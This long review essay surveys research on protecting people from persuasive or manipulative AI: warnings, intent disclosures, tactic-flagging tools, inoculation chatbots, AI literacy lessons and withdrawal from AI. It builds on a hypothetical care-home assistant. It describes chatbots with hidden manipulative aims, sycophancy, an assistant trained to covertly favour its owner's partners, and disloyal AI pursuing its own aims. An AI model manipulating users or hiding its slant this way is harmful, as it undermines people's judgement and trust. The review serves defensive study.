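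A user who is warned that a chatbot may flatter her still doesn't know how often it does, and has to work that out from the same replies. Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic reached that point less often, but they remained vulnerable even when the chatbot stated only true facts. The researchers also mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion kept growing.

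The model gives a reason to expect that any warning that facts have been selected will protect people only partly. It does not explain why warnings worked better against political arguments, since political advocates also select facts.

### When the AI is right

The political questions in these experiments mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides. A smaller shift in opinion could therefore mean that people judged the arguments better, or just that they were more suspicious.

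DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a warning about an AI that was trying to correct people's mistaken beliefs. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

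Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning blocked 28% of the correction. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. Those who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more, like the people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who learned of the chatbot's instructions, but here they were defending a mistake. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards (d = 0.10) and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again (d = 0.20). That reluctance could be the warning's most harmful effect on someone like the daughter, who may have misunderstood her own promise.

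The warnings, topics and scales behind this 28% and Orchinik and Rand's 48% were all different, so the gap between them doesn't show that warnings block bad persuasion more than good. An accusation of partisan bias is also more provocative than a general caution. In the experiment that produced the 28%, people told only that ChatGPT has biases that its developers try to correct resisted less than people told that it favoured the other party.

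None of these experiments tested the same warning both on people talking to an honest AI and on people talking to a misleading one. Until one does, it is safest to assume that a warning weakens any argument that follows, honest or misleading. The wording may matter. The daughter could read that the assistant has instructions to promote care homes, but also that some of its reasons may be good. Guo and colleagues tested a similar reminder that did little for human readers, but those readers had not just learned that the speaker wanted to change their minds.

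### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

People warned beforehand must stay alert throughout the conversation and spot the manipulation themselves. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried pointing it out as it happened. Their interface, DISARM, interrupts the conversation after the AI's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply shows whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. A user who opens the reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be affecting her, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label tallies the manipulation across the whole conversation.

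In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. People moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction (d = 0.50).

This is a larger proportional reduction than any of the warnings achieved, but the experiment made it easier for the interface to work in two ways. Smith and colleagues had told the AI to back off when people resisted, which a determined persuader might not do. They also took the tags from the AI's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier's labels barely matched theirs. DISARM also revealed the AI's hidden aims, which may have contributed as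 much to the result as naming its tactics.

In the transcripts, about 40% of the 1,927 messages written by DISARM users contained no resistance of any kind. Users disputed what the AI had said roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives. Those who disputed its claims more tended to move less towards its aim, while challenging its motives had no clear relation to which way people moved. People who were hard to persuade may have argued more, so this does not prove that arguing protected them. But the pattern is still a reason for the daughter to ask for the rate of falls instead of accusing the assistant of bias.

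*AI Watchdog* describes a tool that uses a separate model to read the conversation, without needing access to the AI's plans. An animated dog alerts the user when the model detects manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with an AI that used scripted manipulative behaviours, such as favouring a brand. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the AI's manipulative recommendations. Alerts at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Versions that explained the tactics beforehand, or required people to write a response to each alert, made no significant difference.

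With only about 30 people in each group, the study was too small to rank the versions. The simple alert, for instance, did not do significantly better than the same alert with a written response (63.0%). The flagging results may be more informative. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and people who received alerts flagged no more than the others. The alerts changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, so someone who came to rely on the alerts might be no safer without them.

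### Warnings in everyday use

All of these experiments tested a warning in a single session, usually one conversation. In daily life, people would see the warning dozens of times, and computer security research shows that people gradually stop noticing repeated warnings. Changing a warning's appearance slows this but does not stop it, according to work that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. People seem particularly likely to stop noticing a general caution like Orchinik and Rand's. It is true of every language model, so it would have to appear on all of them and would tell users nothing specific to the one they are using. An intent disclosure differs between chatbots, so it might hold people's attention longer.

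An intent disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they had written them. The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it could not adjust its approach. A company would have reasons to be less frank, because people who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for organisations that use them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

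Even an honest disclosure can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which people who learned of a human adviser's conflict of interest gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. If the assistant opened by admitting that its owner works with a chain of care homes, the daughter might conclude that it would be candid about everything else.

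An auditor could check the company's disclosure against the assistant's written instructions. But a company can also shape an assistant through training, for example by rewarding it for conversations that end in a visit to one of the homes. The assistant might then learn to favour those homes without being instructed to, and a disclosure that quoted its instructions in full would give the daughter no warning.

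## Practising resistance, with and without an AI opponent

When no notice reveals an assistant's slant, the daughter has to deal with it herself. Practice might prepare her better than a warning. When she practises, she has to think of objections, put them into words and respond to the reply, so she begins the real conversation with arguments she has already used. She might also lose the habit Tomaino observed of not bothering to argue with a machine.

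Beginners often get stuck, as McGuire's students did, and a chatbot could help them then. It can ask for an objection, give a hint if the person can't think of one, and build on what they already think, while a printed page is the same for every reader. Practice against an AI barely made the elite debaters more persuasive, but resisting persuasion may be easier to learn than persuading others.

### A session with MindFort

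In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an exercise of this kind, a website called MindFort, and compared it with older methods. Each participant took four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. One lesson used a chatbot, one an essay and one a writing task, and the fourth was a control with no preparation. The method used for each topic varied between participants.

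In the chatbot version of the dental lesson, participants first rate how certain they are of a true claim, on the same 15-point scale that McGuire used. A chatbot named Forty, which runs on GPT-4o, then presents misconceptions, such as the idea that daily brushing harms tooth enamel, and challenges participants to disprove them. Forty has instructions to draw out their reasoning instead of lecturing them. When one participant wrote that it depended on the toothpaste, Forty asked how to find out which toothpastes are abrasive. The participant answered that some whitening toothpastes contain ingredients that can damage enamel. After the conversation, participants rate their certainty again, read a five-paragraph attack on the claim, which includes misused citations, and give a final rating.

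Like McGuire's supportive defence, the essay supported the true claim without mentioning the misconceptions. In the writing task, participants had to write a short refutation of each of four listed misconceptions, using outside sources but not AI. The table shows the average change in certainty among the 61 people in the analysis.

| Lesson | During the lesson | After the attack | From start to finish |
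|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading an essay | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing refutations | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Talking to the chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The attack lowered people's certainty much less after the chatbot lesson than after no lesson. The chatbot lesson also did better than the reading and writing lessons, but that difference could be due to chance. When Szabó and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's certainty fell without any lesson, the chatbot lesson did significantly better than both. However, the adjustment subtracts the same number from all of a person's scores, so it can't change the difference between two lessons taken by the same person. The significant result probably comes from leaving out different outliers.

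Outliers may also explain why the table's first two columns don't sum to the third, as they should. They sum to −1.51 instead of −0.54 for the essay, and to −0.26 instead of −1.35 for the chatbot. Measured from start to finish, the essay protected people best, but no two lessons differed significantly on that measure. A further analysis that accounted for differences between people and topics found no clear benefit from any of the lessons.

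MindFort shows that people are willing to practise with a chatbot, which they rated about as enjoyable and useful as the other lessons, but it does not show that an hour with Forty would protect the daughter better than a good leaflet. MindFort also used an essay as the attack, as McGuire's experiments did, rather than a conversation.

### Prebunking by article or by conversation

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run just before the 2024 American presidential election. It assigned 5,432 registered voters to one of two topics, errors in voter rolls or voting by non-citizens. Some received prebunking on their topic, written by GPT-4o, and the others received neutral material, such as advice on making a plan to vote. Nearly nine in ten had a conversation with a chatbot, and the rest read articles with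 the same core content. Everyone then read two published articles promoting the rumours and rated how far they agreed with them, from 0 to 10.

Prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points compared with neutral material. Belief fell by about 0.13 points among people who received prebunking and rose by about 0.19 among those who received neutral material. The difference was still 0.20 points when 4,385 of the voters answered again in the week after the election. Prebunking also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points at first, but after the election this gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. By then Republicans, whose candidate had won, had become far more confident in the count, whether or not they had received prebunking.

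Belief in undiscussed rumours on the same topic also fell by nearly half a point, and most of this effect remained after the election. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of broader resistance, but the chatbot could also use general facts about election security from a government agency, and some of these may have answered the undiscussed rumours as well as the discussed ones. People may also have become more likely to dismiss any report of a problem with an election, even a true one. The experiment did not test this possibility.

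In a simple comparison, the article lowered belief by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, although the researchers had predicted that conversation would work better. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. After the election, the reductions were 0.48 points for the article and 0.16 for the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These estimates are rough because only 624 people were in the article groups, but they don't support paying for a chatbot instead of using an article.

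One drawback of conversation is that people have to take part, and about 31% of those assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages. Leaving out people who barely engaged with their chatbot or article raises the overall effect from 0.32 to 0.46. The higher figure is less reliable, though, because people were slightly more likely to disengage when the chatbot discussed rumours rather than neutral topics, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways.

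This chatbot also introduced a rumour, presented the rebuttal and asked for a reaction, whereas Forty made people look for the rebuttal. The experiment therefore compares two ways of explaining something and is a weak test of practice. Its clearest lesson is about the effort needed to produce such material. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes a related experiment in which AI-written articles worked as well without extra human review as with it, once experts had refined the instructions. A dementia charity could produce similar pages quickly if it established the facts first.

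### Learning by catching an AI out

People who use AI every day get some practice without any lesson, and they might learn to resist an assistant that often misleads them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

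On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans. This lead shrank by about one point with each further question, to around four points by the tenth. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also became less persuasive, but human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

The decline could have happened because people grew tired, came to distrust the AI in general, or became better at noticing when it was wrong. Tiredness is the least likely explanation, because it should also have changed how people responded to human persuaders. We can separate the other two by looking at what the AI was arguing for. Compliance fell by 1.58 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer, but by only 0.45 when it argued for the right one, and the smaller decline could be due to chance. Claude's effects on accuracy were similar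 in size, a gain of 12 points when it was right and a loss of 15 when it was wrong, so the two declines should have been similar if people had discounted everything it wrote. Some of the decline therefore seems to come from people learning to notice when Claude was wrong.

General distrust also contributed. Liu and colleagues found that after a person had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude less often overall, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6% before. Knowledgeable people will have had more of these experiences and may have been harder to persuade anyway, but in that case a similar drop should have appeared with human persuaders, and there was almost none. Repetition may also have made the AI easier to resist, since both models used more repetitive phrasing and rhetoric than humans did, according to a count by another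 language model.

People can learn this way only if they already know some of the answers. The daughter could tell if the assistant got something wrong about her mother's illness or the layout of her house, and it would be sensible to test it on such things first. But she has no similar way to check what it says about the meaning of her promise. If the assistant were accurate about everything she could check and one-sided about the rest, she would learn to trust it.

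### Lessons about how AI works

Schools and employers can't wait for people to discover an AI's faults by accident, so many teach AI literacy, or how these systems work and how to use them well. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) argues that explanation alone is not enough. In Komissarov's view, telling students that AI invents facts is like giving them McGuire's supportive reasons, and students need to be fooled by an AI under guidance before they learn when to trust it. The argument fits the quiz results, but Komissarov bases it on informal observations from teaching and acknowledges that it still needs a proper test.

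Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested explanation alone on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

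The pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, significantly more than the other group's 19%. They had become more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling good advice from bad. In signal detection terms, counting rejected wrong answers as hits, their d′ was 0.37, compared with 0.73 in the other group.

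These figures are very uncertain because there were so few pupils, and they are compatible with the lesson having cut reliance on wrong answers by 25 points. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced people's reliance on bad advice from AI, and *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students used a language model in a science task. Four minutes of reading may be too little to have an effect.

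Longer training doesn't guarantee success either. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training still leaned towards ChatGPT's diagnoses when researchers had planted errors in them. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

### Phishing tests at work

Simulated phishing in the workplace is the closest thing to a long-running test of practice against real deception. Many employers send staff emails that imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. These emails arrive unannounced during the working day, and they test what people do rather than what they can recognise when a researcher asks.

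In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, says the training reduced phishing rates by only 1.7%. The compulsory annual cybersecurity course made no visible difference. In KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn't work* (2025), Mirian says that people who had just taken the course were as likely to click as those who had taken it up to a year before.

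About 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The trial is therefore strong evidence about compulsory training as employers usually run it, but weak evidence about practice that people engage in.

The content of the lesson may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues that compared teaching people rules for spotting phishing with mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and pay attention before they respond. Ten days later, the researchers sent a fake email asking for university passwords. The mindfulness group fell for it less often than people who had learned more rules or had no training.

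Unlike a hospital employee, the daughter wants help with a decision that matters to her and knows when the conversation will start, so she would probably spend more than a minute on an exercise. But her task is harder. A phishing email cannot reply to doubts, and the only correct response is not to click. An employee who deletes an honest email by mistake can usually get another copy, but if the daughter dismisses a good argument about her promise, she may never hear it again. The phishing trial is a reason to expect little from resistance training that a company or government imposes on everyone, but it is weaker evidence about training that someone asks for.

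### When the trainer persuades

An AI that helps people practise resisting persuasion is also well placed to persuade them. Forty presented itself as a partner rather than an authority, and praised people for their research. Szabó and colleagues think that this built trust and made participants less guarded and more open to the exercise. That is harmless when the lesson is about brushing teeth, but the same manner could make people more open to a sales pitch. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that interactive exchanges persuaded people more than single messages did, other things being equal, so the format that makes practice attractive would also make a biased trainer more persuasive.

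The trainer chooses which objections to raise, how strong to make them and when an answer is good enough. Suppose the company behind the care-home assistant offers the daughter a free exercise in resisting "scare stories" about care homes. The chatbot raises a weak version of each real worry, such as loneliness among residents, helps her refute it and congratulates her. She finishes with arguments for care homes that she thinks of as her own and a reply ready for her brother. If a researcher later asked whether she understood and endorsed how she had changed her mind, she might well say yes.

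Honest trainers have a milder form of the same problem. The election chatbot moved people towards conclusions the researchers had chosen in advance. That is defensible for a claim about dead voters, because there are records to check, but no records could settle what the daughter owes her mother.

Szabó and colleagues suggest using two chatbots, one to attack a person's belief and one to help the person respond, because a single friendly chatbot did not seem threatening enough. This might be better practice, but it would not remove a bias if the same company ran both. Publishing the lesson would help more. The election chatbot followed a fixed sequence of steps, and Linegar and colleagues archived the scripts so that outsiders could inspect them. But the underlying model could still add things from its general knowledge, so each conversation was partly unscripted and harder to check than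 a printed page, which is the same for everyone.

The daughter could also practise on a decision in which neither she nor the trainer has a stake, such as whether a fictional couple should move abroad. She could have the chatbot argue each side in turn and look for what it left out. A bias about care homes would then have little chance to influence her. It is unclear whether she would still notice a missing fact a week later, in a conversation about her mother.

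## Keeping people away from persuasive content

The daughter could avoid both a biased trainer and a sales pitch by not talking to the assistant. This is easier than practice because she doesn't have to notice a missing fact or think of a reply. But she loses whatever the assistant would have got right, and she gains little if the same persuasion reaches her another way.

People can shield themselves from persuasion or be shielded by others. A company or government might bar certain speakers, such as automated accounts, or certain uses, such as paid advocacy by an AI assistant. A person might use AI less, listen only to a few people she trusts, or hear every argument but decide beforehand that none she can't check will change her mind. This last policy borders on resistance training because it blocks only the arguments' effect on her, not her exposure to them, but like a filter it stops good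 arguments along with bad ones.

| Form of insulation | What it blocks | What still gets through | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI less | Conversations with the assistant, including sound advice | AI arguments that other people repeat | The person herself |
| Barring speakers or uses | Automated accounts or open advocacy | A biased choice of facts | A platform, a developer or a government |
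| Withdrawing into a trusted group | Outsiders, honest or not | The group's own mistakes, and persuasion by its leaders | The group, or whoever runs it |
| Refusing arguments one can't check | Any clever case, true or false | Flattery, fear, and claims from trusted sources | The person, guided by what her circle finds strange |

### Less time, fewer speakers, smaller circles

Cutting down on AI is the easiest of these measures to start and to get around. The daughter's brother may have asked the same assistant about care homes the night before. If he repeats its argument in his own words, she will hear it as his opinion and may trust it more. She could also cut down selectively, by asking the assistant only for things she can check, such as fees, and turning off its memory so it can't return to what she told it about her promise.

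In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) gave a reason to think that how much time people spend with an AI matters. She argued that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in a short exchange with someone they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners have far more influence, but they can give only so much time to one person, and an AI companion has no such limit. Barnes imagined a companion that, after some months, would affect a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner does.

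In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single short conversation with an unfamiliar AI changed people's opinions considerably, which counts against the first half of this argument. But most of the change faded, so Barnes may still be right about lasting influence. She listed limiting contact with AI as a possible defence, but thought it would be hard to keep persuasive systems from spreading while so many people were excited about building powerful AI. She had more hope for methods of telling manipulative systems from informative ones, and doubted that teaching people critical thinking would work on a large scale.

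Barring speakers suits a different problem, persuasive bots flooding a public forum. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people will probably never have to log off and organise in person to escape such bots. Long before then, social media companies would have strong reasons to take harsh measures against the bots, and users would have strong reasons to tolerate the inconvenience. He worries more that companies and governments will use bots as an excuse to strip people of their privacy.

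None of this helps the daughter, because she opened the assistant herself. She would need a rule about what the assistant may do, and Barnes suggested that AI developers forbid customers to use their models for persuasion. That would stop an open sales pitch, but the assistant could still list its partner's homes first. The rule would also need a definition of persuasion. If she asks whether her promise was about a place or about being looked after, a serious answer may well change her mind, so a cautious company might prefer the assistant to decline.

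Withdrawing into a trusted group goes further, and Barnes feared that persuasive AI would drive people to do it. Parents worried that other people's AI systems might manipulate their children would want them to see only material that matched the family's ideology. In her extreme scenario, society splits into groups that can no longer cooperate or reflect together, so withdrawing causes much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

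The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Barnes's essay, thought much of this could happen without charming chatbots. He described AI making propaganda more effective and censorship a hundred times cheaper, so that one censor could do work that once took hundreds of people. He compared populations to territory that ideologies fight over. An ideology with better tools would gain ground and become more dogmatic where it already ruled. He expected defences to improve too and the balance to shift gradually, but thought even a modest decline in public reasoning would leave societies worse at dealing with their other problems.

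His argument shows why it matters so much who decides. A group that protects its members from outside persuasion may block the same pages as a government that censors its citizens, but the group's members agreed to the blocking and can change their minds. That is true only if a member can read an outsider's argument when she asks to, without losing her place in the group.

### Refusing to be argued into things

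Alexander described the most personal form of insulation in an older essay, Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world and found it completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and the replies to those rebuttals convincing too. When he read other cranks, he found that several argued as well as Velikovsky but that their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of these apparently unanswerable arguments had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless on ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and won't change his mind even for an argument he can't fault.

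He points out that probability theory recommends this. Being convinced is evidence for a claim only to the extent that true claims convince people more often than false ones do. By a rough calculation from the success rates in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, human persuaders were about 1.7 times as likely to succeed when arguing for a true answer as for a false one, while AI persuaders were only about 1.1 times as likely.

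Suppose someone gives an answer a 50% chance of being true, and a persuader then convinces her of it. If she knows only that she has been convinced, her confidence should rise to about 63% if the persuader is human, but only to about 53% if it is an AI. A persuader that always succeeded, whether the answer was true or false, would leave it at 50%. So the better AI becomes at arguing for anything, the more sense Alexander's policy makes. But the calculation ignores the content of the argument. If the AI gives a figure that she can look up, the figure is evidence no matter how often the AI persuades people.

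Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and reserves this policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people are right to apply it much more widely, because otherwise any politician, crooked businessman or smooth-talking lover could argue them into anything. They protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird. Their beliefs then depend on the people around them, and he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

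The policy can protect moral judgement too. A law student commenting on the essay had found, while researching the history of eugenics, that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. Some of the US Supreme Court's most brilliant judges voted to uphold a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons, but he reached a better answer than the colleagues who could explain theirs.

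People who rejected strange-sounding arguments would also have rejected the first arguments against slavery. Alexander acknowledges this kind of drawback. He is glad that some people never learn to be helpless in his sense, because only they can find out that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

Alexander could defer to the archaeologists, but there are no experts on what the daughter promised her mother. If she refused all arguments, she would be left with whichever reading of the promise she happened to start with. She might do better to refuse only the arguments she can't judge. She has no way to judge a clever case about the statistics of falls, so she can wait until someone independent has checked it. The argument that her promise was about being looked after depends on her own memories, so she can examine every step of it, though she may still get it wrong.

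### Letting AI systems compete while people think

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed insulating a whole society's deliberation from competition. Deliberation here means thinking about what we want, learning about the world, and talking through disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Christiano worries that competition pushes people towards whatever beliefs spread best or help them win, and that this will get worse as AI speeds up competition. Competition may change people's values before they have a chance to decide what they value.

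People could agree to stop competing until they have finished thinking, but such an agreement would be very hard to reach. Christiano suggests that they let the competition continue but keep it from affecting their thinking. Each person or group would have AI systems compete on their behalf, earning money and providing security. Owners would not need to tell the systems their ultimate goals, because money and safety are useful for almost any purpose. They could meanwhile think and talk at a human pace, and later tell the systems how to use the gains. If the systems were competent and loyal, the competition would have little effect on the conclusions people reached. The plan fails without loyal systems, because the AI that competes best may pursue its own aims.

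On a small scale, an AI that works for the daughter could reserve refundable places in two care homes, arrange a night carer and deal with every salesperson. She and her brother would then have a month to talk, with no deadline and nobody selling them anything.

Christiano himself raises serious problems with the idea. The hardest is that persuasion falls on both sides of his distinction. People need one another's experience and arguments to think well, and the person who holds a view is often the one who defends it best. But the same conversation also lets each person mislead the other. The brother may know things about their mother that the daughter doesn't, and he may also want to avoid taking his turn at nights. If he asks a perfectly loyal AI to help him persuade his sister, it will. Fear of such persuasion could also start a race in which each side hurries to become cleverer than the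 other, though both would rather take their time. Christiano knows of no clean solution.

The groups could separate and think alone, perhaps for a very long time, but they would learn nothing from one another and might not be able to trust each other afterwards. A group that had thought honestly and one that had learned to manipulate would both ask to explain their conclusions, and might begin with the same words. Anyone who believed in superhuman persuasion would have good reason not to listen to either. Christiano suggests that groups might share detailed records of their history, or agree on rules against manipulation before they separate. The second idea seems more practical, since it doesn't require anyone to judge a stranger's sincerity later.

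Another objection is that AI protection would stop competition from correcting some mistakes. A community with terrible habits of reasoning normally loses influence to communities that see the world more accurately. Somebody who never asks what her wealth is for tends to lose it to people who care more about the future. If AI systems protected their influence and wealth, both would keep them however badly they reasoned. Christiano finds this frightening, but on balance still favours his proposal.

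Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose earlier writing influenced the essay, pressed this point in the comments. He suggested that today's standards of reasoning, which he traces to the European Enlightenment, spread largely through conquest or because other societies had to keep up. Without that pressure, the standards might drift the way clothing fashions do, and nobody knows how to prevent it. Dai estimated that humanity will lose well over half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation.

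Christiano guessed that about 20% of the potential value would be lost. Half of this loss would come from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and competition might prevent about half of those. The rest would come from harder problems that competition would mostly not solve. By his figures, giving up competitive pressure would therefore lose roughly 5% of the potential value, which might be acceptable if people could then choose their values freely.

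Dai and Christiano disagree mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. As evidence of decline, Dai described intelligent friends he could not talk out of believing that the 2020 American election had been stolen. Christiano saw little evidence that societies get stuck permanently. There is little evidence for either position. The example of Dai's friends shows that clever people can hold a false belief for months, but not that they will hold it forever, and there are few historical examples of societies without competition.

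Among easily avoided failures, Christiano worries most that people will use AI to commit themselves irrevocably to a view before they have finished thinking, so he would restrict some binding commitments. This could protect people even where insulation fails, because someone who has listened to the wrong argument could still change course. For the daughter, a trial month in a care home would likewise keep the decision reversible.

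Slow deliberation could also undermine the plan. If one side's AI gains far more power while both sides are still talking, they can no longer make a fair bargain as equals. In the essay, Christiano imagined people having ten years or more to deliberate, but in the comments he conceded that this might not be realistic.

### Six weeks without Facebook

Researchers have paid thousands of people to leave social media, but no experiment has insulated people from persuasive AI on this scale. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such social media experiment, conducted with Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before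 the American presidential election. The others received $25 to deactivate for one week, so that everyone experienced leaving.

Most people kept to the agreement. On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15–20% of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with about 90% before the experiment. The table shows, in standard deviations, the estimated effects of staying off the platform completely for those five weeks.

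| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | −0.03 (could be chance) | No clear effect |
| Political participation | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Hostility between parties | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Polarisation on issues | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 unlikely | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 unlikely |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 unlikely | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 unlikely |

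The result for knowledge combines two opposite changes. People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.10 standard deviations. They missed, for example, the news that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They may also have become slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation circulating at the time, by 0.04 standard deviations, though this was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Both changes are small compared with the gap between people with and without a college degree, which is more than half a standard deviation. But they are what we would expect from a barrier that blocks good and bad content alike.

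Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout hardly changed. Deactivating Facebook may also have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The experiment also measured how much political information still reached people who left Facebook in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Facebook users in the control group whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day on the app. People who left put about a quarter of that time into Instagram, other social media and news apps. They reported getting political information about 25 times a week instead of 26, a fall of only 4%.

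Removing only political advertisements had even less effect. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the same six weeks. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on Facebook advertising* (2025), reports no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, participation or the perceived legitimacy of the election. Most presidential advertisements had gone to the party's own supporters, and fundraising advertisements were the most common kind, so there was less persuasion to remove than one might expect.

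According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, $1,000 of extra advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched sides. An effect this small wouldn't be noticeable in the average user's opinions, but it may be good value for a campaign. So an experiment that finds no clear change in the average person doesn't show that the persuasion is harmless.

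### What a feed can reveal about a conversation

Avoiding a persuasive AI should affect a person's opinion on the question it argues much more than giving up Facebook affected people's opinions, at least for a while. The average Facebook user in the control group spent 43 minutes a day on the app, or about 25 hours in five weeks, yet people who gave it up ended with much the same opinions. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' opinions moved by more than ten points in about 15 minutes. A Facebook feed mixes family photographs with conflicting messages, and much of its political content matches what the reader already believes. The AI in those experiments argued one side of one question and answered every reply.

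The 4% figure may not apply to AI assistants either. Facebook users could still turn to television, friends and other apps. If the daughter takes most of her questions to one assistant, giving it up would remove much more of what she hears about care homes, both true and false. But if her friends and her mother's doctor use similar assistants, she may still hear the same arguments from them.

Only about one in 200 of the Facebook users invited to the study agreed to join and were willing to deactivate for the money, so the results may not apply to other users. People who can't imagine a month without an AI companion are probably those it influences most, and they would be the least likely to volunteer for a similar study of AI companions. An experiment on individuals also can't show what would happen if everybody left at once, because newspapers and campaigns would then adapt.

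The drawbacks probably carry over better. People who cut off a source that mixes useful and misleading material lose some of both. Someone who stops using an assistant that is usually right about medicines and sometimes biased about care homes may end up worse informed overall, even if they are never persuaded to buy anything.

### Limits on teenagers' chatbots

Lawmakers and companies have begun to require that people be shielded from conversational AI, mainly children. In 2021, Barnes described an optimistic scenario for the next five years in which people worried that the young were spending more time with AI than with one another, and governments banned romantic chatbots for under-18s. The measures introduced since then vary considerably in strictness.

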